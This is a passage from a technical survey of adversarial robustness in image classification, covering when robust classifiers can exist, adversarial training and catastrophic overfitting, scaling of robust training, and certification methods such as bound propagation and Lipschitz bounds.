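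The results so far show that robust classification fails when classes are spread out. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must be like for it to succeed. They prove that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be localized, meaning that nearly all of its pictures lie in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. (Pal and colleagues call such a class "concentrated". The term "localized" comes from Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who chose it to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.)

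The proof concerns the region where the classifier answers "cat", and assumes that all pictures lie in a ball of radius 1. A picture of a cat is safe only if its whole neighbourhood lies in the "cat" region, so it must be at least ε inside the region's boundary. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality implies that removing a layer of thickness ε from any region in the ball leaves at most (1 − ε)ᴰ of its volume. With ε = 0.01, at most 97% of the volume remains in three dimensions, and at most 4 parts in 10¹⁴ remain in 3,072 dimensions. If the classifier is robust for most pictures of cats, those pictures must all lie in the volume that remains.

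Localization is necessary but not sufficient, because two localized classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be well separated. In the simplest case, each class has its own set, and any two sets are more than 2ε apart. A classifier can then give each class's label to everything within ε of that class's set. These enlarged sets do not overlap, so every neighbour gets the correct label. If the sets leave out a share δ of each class, and a further share γ lies too close to another class, at most δ + γ of the pictures are vulnerable.

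Their example of such data uses a sphere with a cap of radius 0.1 around one pole. One class lies in the cap, with every distance from the pole up to 0.1 equally likely. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The classifier puts its boundary at the edge of the cap. An attacker who can move a point by at most 0.01 can push only the outer tenth of the first class across the boundary. Nearly all of the second class lies close to the equator, too far from the boundary to be pushed across, so about 5% of all points are vulnerable if the classes are equally common.

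The first class is safe because of how it is spread within the cap. If it were spread evenly, more than 99.99% of it would lie within 0.01 of the edge in 100 dimensions. Instead, its density rises without limit towards the pole. This makes U infinite and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues uninformative, so the two results are consistent.

### Measurements on real pictures

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether classes of real pictures are localized. They used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed (VegSeed), photographs of 30 dishes (Food-30), and images from ten AI image generators, classified by generator (ResynthDB). For each class, they fitted a box around all its pictures, with sides along the directions in which the pictures vary most and least. They then computed λ, where the volume of the box is e^(−λD). A class that filled the whole cube would have λ = 0.

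| Pictures | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes together | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, all classes together | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes together | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

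At 32 × 32, a λ of 0.80 means the class fits into about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube's volume. The typical side of the box is e^(−0.80), or 45% of the full brightness range. At 96 × 96, the typical side is about 5% of the range.

Values this large make the bound for the cube uninformative at any realistic attack size. U is at least e^(λD), so the bound is useful only if an attacker's average squared change per image value exceeds roughly λ/π. For λ = 0.80 that threshold is 0.25, equivalent to changing every image value by half the full range. The usual limit of 8/255 per value is about a sixteenth of that half-range change.

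The estimates of λ are rough. Measuring a box in D dimensions requires more than D pictures per class, and VegSeed has only 300, so the researchers made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe the enlarged set as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. A 96 × 96 picture has 27,648 dimensions, only slightly fewer than the number of pictures, which tends to make the box look thinner than it should. Even so, λ would have to fall from 0.80 to about 0.003 before the bound gave any information about a change of 8/255 in every value.

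The rows for all classes together give some reason for more caution about whether the classes are separated. Much of the localization is common to the whole collection, presumably because all photographs have smooth areas where nearby pixels are similar. A small volume for each class doesn't show that the classes are far apart, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check whether classes of natural images are.

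They therefore attacked real classifiers instead. They trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four training or defence methods, four resolutions and the three collections. For each network, they measured how large a change was needed to make it mislabel 90% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. The table gives this change for the most robust of the 16 networks at the lowest and highest resolutions, converted from mean squared error. "Typical change" is the square root of the average squared change per colour value.

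| Pictures | Typical change, 64 × 64 | Typical change, 400 × 400 | L2 distance, 64 × 64 | L2 distance, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 levels | 1.7 levels | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 levels | 0.4 levels | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per value shrank as the resolution rose, and with a few exceptions the same happened for the other networks. The attacks became harder to see, but the errors moved farther away in straight-line (L2) distance because there were 39 times as many values to change.

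In earlier work, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that this does not change the best achievable robustness per pixel, so a higher resolution does not by itself make the task harder. Ordinarily trained networks still became easier to fool on the larger digits, whereas adversarially trained ones behaved much as the theorem predicts. The decline with resolution could therefore come from how networks are trained. But high-resolution photographs contain detail that enlarged digits lack, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks.

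### A robust classifier that is too hard to find

Even if a robust classifier exists, a program may not be able to learn it. Bubeck and colleagues show that a shortage of data is unlikely to be the obstacle. If a list of candidate classifiers includes a robust one, a program can test every candidate on the training pictures and their neighbourhoods, and the number of pictures it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. (The section on training covers how much data robust training needs in practice.) The difficulty is the time this testing takes, because the list may be exponentially long.

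The paper then constructs a task in which no practical shortcut exists for a large family of learning methods. The points of both classes look like bell-curve noise in almost every direction. In a few secret directions, the values of one class cluster at certain positions, and those of the other class cluster in the gaps between them. Anyone who knows the secret directions can tell the classes apart, even after a fairly large change to the points. But the clusters match a bell curve in their average, spread and many further statistics, so a learner that doesn't know the directions can hardly detect them.

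Finally, they add one more coordinate, which is 0 for the first class and a small number ρ for the second. A simple linear classifier can now separate the classes perfectly using this coordinate, but an attacker can defeat it with a change of size ρ. Algorithms that learn from averages over the data, which include the gradient methods used to train neural networks, would need exponentially many queries to learn a classifier that withstands changes larger than ρ. Like the faint, predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs, the extra coordinate is easy to learn and easy to reverse.

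*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a second task, which extends the difficulty to every efficient algorithm. One class consists of truly random strings, and the other of outputs from a pseudo-random generator, which expands a short secret into a long string that looks random. The generator has far fewer possible outputs than there are strings, so nearly all random strings are far from any output, and a very robust classifier exists. But an efficient algorithm that learned to tell the two classes apart would break the generator. The result therefore depends on a standard but unproven cryptographic assumption.

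Both tasks are artificial. In the first version of the work, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) call a similar result for natural data the most important open question, and note that there is no agreed definition of a natural distribution of images. The constructions show that a robust classifier can exist and still be infeasible to find, but they give no evidence that this is true for photographs.

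### People as an existence proof

Bubeck et al. and Pal et al. both cite human vision as evidence that robust classifiers exist. The argument is strong at small budgets, and partly true by definition, because the true label of a photograph is the one that people would give it. If a budget is so small that this label never changes within a neighbourhood, then the rule "answer as a careful person would" labels every neighbour correctly. Fawzi et al. conclude that if people are robust to small changes, photographs cannot come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional.

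However, nobody has tested people as severely as networks. An attacker can compute the gradient of a network but not of a person, so experiments on people have used changes designed to mislead machines. Those changes had small effects, but a change designed for a particular person might mislead them more. Any figure for human robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound too. And even if people are fully robust, we can't learn from that alone how to train a network to match them.

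The theorems show that no classifier can be robust on data that is spread out enough, but that a robust classifier always exists when the classes are localized and well separated. Real classes appear to be localized, so the bound for the cube does not rule out a complete defence at the usual perturbation sizes. Nobody has shown that photographs of different classes are far enough apart, or that a practical training method can find a robust classifier if they are.

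## Training on neighbours: listed, sampled and worst-case

Ordinary training uses only the photographs themselves, so a natural remedy is to train on their neighbours too, giving each neighbour the label of its original. A CIFAR-10 picture has 10³⁷⁸⁰ neighbours, too many to train on them all or even to list them at regular intervals. A defender can instead draw neighbours at random or search for the one that the classifier currently gets most wrong. Random drawing mostly protects against random noise. Searching is the basis of adversarial training, the most common defence.

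### Why a list cannot cover the neighbours

An image has too many neighbours to list, even if each pixel can change only by the smallest possible amount. AI Village's blog post *Dimensionality and Adversarial Examples* counts the versions of one MNIST digit in which each of the 784 pixels either keeps or flips its last bit. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ of them, or about 10²³⁶.

A list could be shorter if each entry stood for all the images close to it. At a budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 neighbourhood is a cube 16 levels wide in each of 3,072 directions. Cutting it into cubes of half that width gives two per direction, or 2³⁰⁷² (about 10⁹²⁵) in total, and the defender would train on the centre of each. This would work only if the network gave one label to everything within 4/255 of each centre, so the method requires half the robustness it is meant to produce. Halving the width again lowers that requirement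 to 2/255 but raises the count to about 10¹⁸⁵⁰.

These counts are for a single training picture, and a defence also has to work on new photographs. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, calculated how much of the relevant space the neighbourhoods of a training set can cover. They assume that photographs lie on a surface with k dimensions inside the full space of D dimensions. The defence must then correctly label a "tube" that contains everything within an L2 distance ε of the surface. The neighbourhoods of n training pictures fill at most this share of the tube:

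n · (εᵏ / V) · πᵏᐟ² · Γ((D − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(D/2 + 1)

V is the k-dimensional volume of the surface, and Γ is the factorial function shifted by one, so Γ(m + 1) = m! for whole numbers m. For example, suppose the surface is a flat ten-dimensional sheet with sides twice the budget, and there are 50,000 training pictures.

1. The sheet's volume is (2ε)¹⁰, so εᵏ/V is 1/1,024.
2. π⁵ is about 306.
3. The ratio of the Γ terms is 1,531!/1,536!, or about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶.
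4. Multiplying these by 50,000 gives about 1.8 × 10⁻¹², so the training pictures' neighbourhoods cover at most two parts in a trillion of the tube.

The share is so small because nearly all of the tube's volume is near its outer edge. Half of the volume is more than 99.97% of the budget away from the sheet. By Pythagoras's theorem, a training picture's neighbourhood reaches such a point only if the picture is almost directly below it, within about 2% of the budget sideways.

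This is a serious problem for a classifier that is reliable only inside the neighbourhoods of its training pictures. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) notes that training methods that search only those neighbourhoods cannot reach most of the tube. But a classifier can be right in places that training never covered. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each picture the label of the closest training picture. A point directly above one sheet is still closer to that sheet than to a parallel sheet of another class, even if no training neighbourhood contains it. In their example with two such sheets, this classifier needs fewer training pictures than one that relies on coverage, by a factor of at least 2ᵏᐟ². The covering argument therefore rules out defence by coverage alone, and a successful method has to generalise from the neighbours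 it trains on to the rest.

### Training on random noise

The simplest way to sample neighbours is to add fresh random noise to a picture each time training uses it. This works well against noise of the same kind. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with Gaussian noise of varying strength, which raised its average accuracy on noisy pictures from 40.3% to 67.5%. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that adding noise to as little as 5% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures substantially lowers a network's loss on noisy test pictures.

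But the benefit is narrow. Ford and colleagues' ImageNet network labelled 57% of pictures correctly at one test's highest noise level, but only 10% when the same noisy pictures came from compressed JPEG files. Its accuracy on pictures with artificial fog fell from 60% to 54%. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of standard deviation 0.15 (on a scale from 0 to 1) labelled 99.9% of noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures.

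Noise training helps much less against an attacker. Ford and colleagues found a moderate gain, smaller than that from training on worst-case neighbours. Sutton and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with every colour value shifted at random by up to half the brightness range, an L2 distance of about 16. Attacks on the pictures that remained vulnerable succeeded with changes averaging only 0.06 to 0.13 in L2 distance, less than a hundredth of the size of the noise.

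The formula for flat boundaries, d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), helps to explain this. Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes through the training set, using about 200 noisy copies of each picture. An error that affects fewer than one copy in 200 will often not appear in training. With σ = 0.1, an error rate of one in 200 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.26, about half of the usual L2 budget. For a distance of 0.5, the error rate is so low that training would need millions of copies of a picture to include one such error. This is only a rough guide, because what networks learn from one picture also affects how they classify others. Stronger noise would increase the distance for a given error rate, but the test accuracy of 77.5% shows how hard it is to keep the error rate low even in moderate noise.

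### Searching for the worst neighbour

Mądry and colleagues instead train on the neighbour with the highest loss. They look for weights θ that solve

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε

Here E is the average over pictures x with correct labels y, and δ is the change to the picture. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. If the loss at the worst neighbour is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the classifier gives the correct class a probability above one half for every neighbour. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea using scores. The classifier labels the whole neighbourhood correctly exactly when the correct class has the highest score at the worst neighbour.

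For CIFAR-10, with a budget of eight levels, Mądry and colleagues' training program repeats the following steps.

1. Take a small batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Move each picture to a random point in its neighbourhood.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take seven steps of projected gradient descent, each of two levels, to raise the loss.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered pictures, using the original labels.
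5. Shift the weights to lower that loss, discard the altered pictures, and take the next batch.

The program must search again every time it returns to a picture, because the weights have changed and the old worst neighbour may now be harmless. Each search step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so a seven-step search adds seven passes to the one ordinary training needs. With a ten-step search, the common choice for CIFAR-10, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

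Step 5 may not lower the inner maximum, because the worst neighbour moves when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, shows that for a smooth loss, the gradient at the exact worst neighbour gives a direction that lowers the maximum. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because neural networks are not perfectly smooth and the search finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss under attack fell steadily throughout training.

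Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. An ordinarily trained network of the same design reached 95.2% on clean pictures. Very small networks trained with their method gave every picture the same label, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers of the same size.

### Why correcting one neighbour can correct many

The clearest case is the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, where about 10⁷⁴⁹ sign patterns flipped the label. A search finds the worst of these, in which all 3,072 signs reduce the lead. If training increases the lead until even that pattern fails to flip the label, the others must fail too, because each reduces the lead by less. A randomly drawn pattern would teach the classifier almost nothing, because it barely changes the lead.

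Neural networks have many separate peaks in the loss, so correcting one might leave the others in place. But when Mądry and colleagues ran their 100,000 searches per test picture on adversarially trained networks, they found only much lower peaks, again with no outliers. Training had not used any neighbours of these pictures, so this is good evidence that the correction spreads well beyond the neighbours found in training.

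The correction can fail to spread when the search for worst-case neighbours is too weak, when the images were not in the training set, or when the attacker uses a different distance measure or a larger perturbation budget. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) describes adversarial training as pushing the decision boundary away from the image, but says that the training method largely determines which attacks the model resists.

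### Sudden collapse with one-step searches

The search that needs the least computation takes a single step along the signs of the gradient. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares this with a version that adds random noise before the step. It trains the same type of large network on CIFAR-10 with each method and measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| L∞ budget | One step: clean | One step: robust | Noise, then one step: clean | Noise, then one step: robust |
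|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.81% | 74.72% | 89.27% | 73.14% |
| 4/255 | 87.86% | 61.58% | 86.34% | 59.81% |
| 8/255 | 84.89% | 0.00% | 74.73% | 41.65% |

At small budgets the loss is nearly linear, so one step lands close to the worst neighbour, and correcting that neighbour corrects the rest. At 8/255 the network can learn to label the end point of the step correctly while mislabelling other neighbours. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, also depends on the step size. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that at a budget of 8/255, training with steps larger than 11/255 ended in 0% robust accuracy. Their remedy is to periodically run a multi-step attack on some training images and stop training when accuracy under that attack suddenly falls.

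The collapse is fast and easy to miss. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a network whose accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the training set. In a repeat run with more frequent measurements, most of the fall took only 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% around the same time, and the network still resisted the one-step attack used in training. Before the collapse, the one-step and ten-step attacks pointed in similar directions (a cosine of 0.82, where 1 means identical). Afterwards they were perpendicular, so training against the one-step attack no longer protected against the ten-step attack.

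He, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that a one-step change carries traces of the network that produced it, and that the collapse happens when the network starts to recognise those traces instead of the object. To study why further training doesn't undo the damage, Pan moved the weights gradually from a running average of their past values, which was still robust, to their values after the collapse. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. This result is consistent with the first explanation, because a network that recognises the attack's traces can keep its training loss low without being robust.

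Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under a ten-step attack falls more than eight percentage points below its best value. Combined with a stronger one-step method, this reached a robust accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 50.49% of a multi-step method with averaged weights. A run took about an hour, versus about two for standard multi-step training. Half of the runs collapsed without resets, compared with none of the four that used them. Pan calculates that, with so few runs, the true collapse rate with resets could still be as high as 53%.

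### Other distances and larger budgets

Training with a strong search protects a network against the neighbours the search covers, but often not against others. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' network lost accuracy sharply when changes slightly exceeded the limit of 0.3 used in training. In their own gradient search, the network also appeared to resist large L2 changes, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite later attacks that reduced its accuracy to 35% under L2 changes and to 0% under changes to a limited number of pixels.

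The researchers behind those attacks called this overfitting to the L∞ distance. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell disagree, because the best boundary for one distance can be a poor one for another. They show this with two concentric spheres, one for each class. With the 500 dimensions and radii of 1 and 1.3 that Gilmer and colleagues used, the best boundary for L2 attacks is the sphere halfway between them, 0.15 from each. The best boundary for L∞ attacks is the set of points equally far from both spheres in L∞ distance. By their formula, some of these points are at an L2 distance of only 0.033 from the inner sphere. A network that learned this boundary perfectly would be as robust as possible to L∞ changes, but an L2 attacker could still defeat it with less than a quarter of the change needed to cross the halfway sphere.

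Training on worst-case neighbours can also make a network worse at handling changes outside the chosen set. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on pictures with severely altered contrast. It labelled 55% of them correctly, compared with 85% for an ordinarily trained network.

### Why robust training needs more pictures

A network can also learn to label the neighbours of its training pictures correctly yet mislabel neighbours of new pictures. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network until it classified the whole training set correctly even under attack. It classified about 87% of unaltered test pictures correctly, but only 47% under attack.

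They also proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. For example, suppose that in their model each of 3,072 values averages +1 or −1 in one class, in a pattern the learner doesn't know, and the other class has the opposite pattern. Random variation with a standard deviation of 4.5 is added to every value.

1. The learner takes one example of the first class and uses its values as the weights of a linear classifier. A new example of that class then scores 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,180. The score has the wrong sign less than 1% of the time, so one example is enough for good clean accuracy.
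2. An attacker who can move every value by ε shifts the score by ε times the total size of the weights. That total is about 11,300, most of it from random variation in the single example. A change of 0.27 per value therefore flips a typical new example.
3. If the learner averages 55 examples instead, the random part of each weight shrinks from 4.5 to about 0.6. The total size of the weights falls to about 3,150, and the attacker now needs a change of 0.98 per value.

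No method could do much better, because changing each value by 1 makes the two classes identical. The number 55 is roughly √3,072. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to ε²√D, and that no learning method can improve on this by more than a factor of about log D. High-resolution pictures would therefore need more examples than small ones.

Photographs may not follow this model, and a second model in the same paper gives a very different result. In the second model, every value is either fully on or fully off, so the classifier can round each altered value back to the nearest extreme. This removes the attack completely, and one example is then enough for robustness too. MNIST digits are almost black and white, which helps to explain why defences worked much better on them than on colour photographs.

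More data helped on CIFAR-10, and most of it was artificial. Diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, can supply many millions of training pictures. Wang and colleagues' 2023 defence used such pictures to reach a robust accuracy of 70.69%, according to Bartoldson and colleagues, who then trained a larger network on 500 million samples and reached 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. One of their networks, trained only on artificial pictures, still reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%.

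Pan, Tang and colleagues asked in *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) whether artificial training pictures are similar enough to the test pictures to inflate the scores. If they are, part of the improvement would not carry over to new photographs.

### Current results and their cost

Bunzel also measured how much clean accuracy the defended classifiers lose. The table gives the average loss in percentage points, first compared with the best ordinary classifier and then with an ordinary classifier of the same or a similar design. The last two columns describe the most robust classifier in each group.

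| Pictures and budget | Mean loss against the best | Mean loss against a similar design | Most robust: clean | Most robust: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The comparison with similar designs is fairer, because many defended classifiers use designs that were never among the most accurate. It is still approximate, because about half of the matches are to a related design rather than the same one. The loss is much larger with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 than with the ten of CIFAR-10. The loss has also shrunk over time. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of defended classifiers rose from 60.25% for those published in 2020 to 77.35% for those published in 2024.

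The newest classifiers in the ranking date from 2024, and all four in the last two columns use *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modifies a network after training by suppressing small variations in its internal signals. This might hide errors from an attack without removing them, so Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues designed an attack for their own method and tried it on a small CIFAR-10 network. Robust accuracy was still higher with the modification (53.56% or 55.26%, depending on the setting) than without it (51.56%), but this test is weaker evidence about the large networks at the top of the ranking.

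More recent work has mostly reduced the computation robust training needs or the clean accuracy it loses. Pan's one-step method is an example for small images. On ImageNet, *Generalist++* (2025) saves computation by using three search steps instead of ten. Its standard 50-layer network reaches a clean accuracy of 65.48%, compared with 64.02% for standard adversarial training, and its robust accuracy is 0.92 points higher. Both networks are far less accurate than the leading ImageNet classifiers. Gains in robust training can also require very long training runs. Three of the four robust ImageNet networks that Reznik and colleagues studied had gone through the training set 300 times.

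### How far larger networks and more data could go

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how much robustness further scaling would bring. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures, using generators of varying quality. They then fitted the results with the formula

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Mᵝ + E

N is the number of weights, M is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Better artificial pictures lower both B and E. With good pictures, N and M should grow at about the same rate, so the best use of 100 times as much computation is to train a network roughly ten times as large on roughly ten times as many pictures. Earlier defences used networks that were too large for their data. By following the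 formula, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record by about one point with the same computation and a network less than a third of the size.

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%, even with perfect artificial pictures. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the paper's best network. By the paper's estimate, 25,000 leading processors would need around 3,000 years. The prediction is very uncertain because it extends to almost a billion times more computation than was measured, and it applies only to this training method and type of network. A more efficient method could reduce the computation needed and possibly change the limit.

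To find out where the limit comes from, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 altered test pictures that their best network got wrong. They were 25% less accurate on these than on the unaltered versions. If people labelled the other 7,371 altered pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

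This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that people rarely mislabel a single altered picture, even after changes of 16 levels. The type of network under attack may explain the difference, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that changes designed to fool a robust network are more likely to fool people too. CIFAR-10 pictures are also very small, so they have less detail to show what the object is.

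The human study is weak evidence for an exact limit, because it had only three participants, all of whom worked on the project, and nobody checked the 7,371 pictures that the network labelled correctly. It does suggest that a budget of 8/255 is too large for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test pictures, because some of their neighbours no longer fit the original label. A robust accuracy of 100% is therefore the wrong target at this budget. Even so, the best defended classifier is about 15 points below the estimate for people, and such neighbours cannot explain that gap.

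## Proving the label for a whole neighbourhood at once

Attacks give only an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy. A lower bound requires certificates, which are proofs that no neighbour within a budget changes the label. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and a program can certify. In the earlier example, attacks failed on 6,000 of 10,000 pictures. If a program can certify 4,500 of those, the robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%.

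A proof can cover a whole neighbourhood without checking each image, because it uses limits that apply to all of them. Suppose a linear classifier looks at three pixels and the correct class leads by 50 points. Adding one level of brightness to the first, second or third pixel changes the lead by 2, −1 or 3 points respectively. Changes of up to eight levels per pixel can lower the lead by at most (2 + 1 + 3) × 8 = 48 points, so all 17³ = 4,913 neighbours keep the correct label. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, the same sum has 3,072 terms and determines whether all of about 10³⁷⁸⁰ neighbours keep the correct label.

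Proving the label is harder for neural networks because they have nonlinear steps between their sums. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, a paper from 2026, sorts the methods for handling this into relaxation (which includes bound propagation), Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing.

### Pushing ranges through a network

The most common nonlinear step is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Bound propagation tracks the range of values each neuron can take as the image varies over its neighbourhood.

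Suppose a picture has two pixels, which change by a and b, each between −8 and 8 levels. One neuron computes ReLU(a + b) and the other computes ReLU(a − b). The correct class leads by 20 minus the sum of the two outputs.

1. Both a + b and a − b lie between −16 and 16.
2. After the ReLU, both outputs lie between 0 and 16.
3. The lead is therefore at least 20 − 16 − 16 = −12.

A negative lead would mean a wrong label, so this calculation doesn't prove that every neighbour is labelled correctly. In fact all 289 are, and the lead never falls below 4. The first neuron reaches 16 only when b is 8, and the second only when b is −8, so they can't both reach 16 for the same neighbour. The calculation misses this because the two neurons' ranges are computed separately.

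A better method keeps formulas instead of plain ranges. For inputs between −16 and 16, ReLU(z) never exceeds z/2 + 8, the straight line that joins its two end points. The two outputs therefore add up to at most (a + b)/2 + 8 + (a − b)/2 + 8. The b terms cancel, leaving a + 16, which is at most 24, so the lead is at least 20 − 24 = −4. This bound is much closer to the true minimum lead, but it doesn't prove the label because it is still negative.

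### Loose bounds in deep networks, and how to tighten them

Plain ranges get looser as layers are added. Suppose each layer outputs the sum and difference of its two inputs, and added constants keep everything positive so that the ReLUs change nothing. Two such layers turn input changes of a and b, each between −8 and 8, into changes of 2a and 2b, which lie between −16 and 16. The range method gives −32 to 32 because it doubles the width at each layer. After 20 layers, its ranges are 1,024 times as wide as the true ones.

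Formulas would give the exact answer in this example. They lose accuracy only at a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, where a straight line approximates the ReLU's bent graph. But deep networks have many such ReLUs, and loose bounds in one layer leave the signs of more inputs uncertain in the next.

Branch-and-bound removes the looseness by splitting the problem into cases. Each case fixes whether a chosen neuron's input is positive, so the ReLU becomes an exact formula. For the two-pixel network, three cases are enough.

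| Case | Lead | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|
| a − b is not positive | 20 − ReLU(a + b) | 4 |
| a − b is positive, a + b is not | 20 − (a − b) | 4 |
| Both are positive | 20 − 2a | 4 |

The lead is positive in every case, which proves the label for the whole neighbourhood. If a case had failed, the program would have split it again until it either proved the label or found an adversarial example. The number of cases can double with each split, so a network with 100 undecided neurons could require 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Good bounds matter because they let the program settle a case before splitting every neuron.

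The leading program of this kind is α,β-CROWN. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), ranks it first of 13 tools. The α and β in its name are two sets of numbers that it tunes. Where an output adds to the lead, the program needs a line below the ReLU, and any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid. The α values are these slopes, which the program adjusts by gradient ascent to get the highest lower bound. The β values add the assumption that defines each case, such as "a − b is not positive", to the formulas. The program also adds linear constraints that rule out impossible combinations of neurons, and it runs on graphics processors to bound many cases at once.

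Proofs can take a lot of work, so the competition's organisers allow up to six hours for a set of problems, or 3.6 minutes per picture if the set has 100. A tool that runs out of time on a picture scores nothing for it. A correct answer earns 10 points, but because an unsound proof is worse than none, a wrong answer loses 150 points.

Network size has long been the main limit on exact methods. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) wrote that these methods had not gone beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, and had reached that size only with networks trained to be easier to verify, which limited what the networks could express. The first layer of a ResNet-50 alone has about 800,000 activations. The tools have improved since then, but the other two methods avoid the problem by using classifiers that are easy to certify from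 the start.

### Dividing the lead by its greatest rate of change

If a car has 70 kilometres of fuel left, nobody needs to check every road to know that it can drive 60. A Lipschitz certificate uses the same reasoning. A function's Lipschitz constant, K, is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the correct class leads by m and the lead has a Lipschitz constant of K, the label is safe within a distance of

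radius = m / K

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines m as the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose these scores are 2.9 and 2.2, so m = 0.7. Suppose also that moving the picture by any L2 distance moves the list of scores by at most the same L2 distance. Over a distance of 1, m falls most if the top score drops by 0.707 and the other rises by 0.707, so m can fall by at most √2, or about 1.41, per unit of distance. The label is therefore certain not to change within a radius of 0.7/√2 ≈ 0.495. This certifies the picture for a budget of 0.42 but falls slightly short of the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

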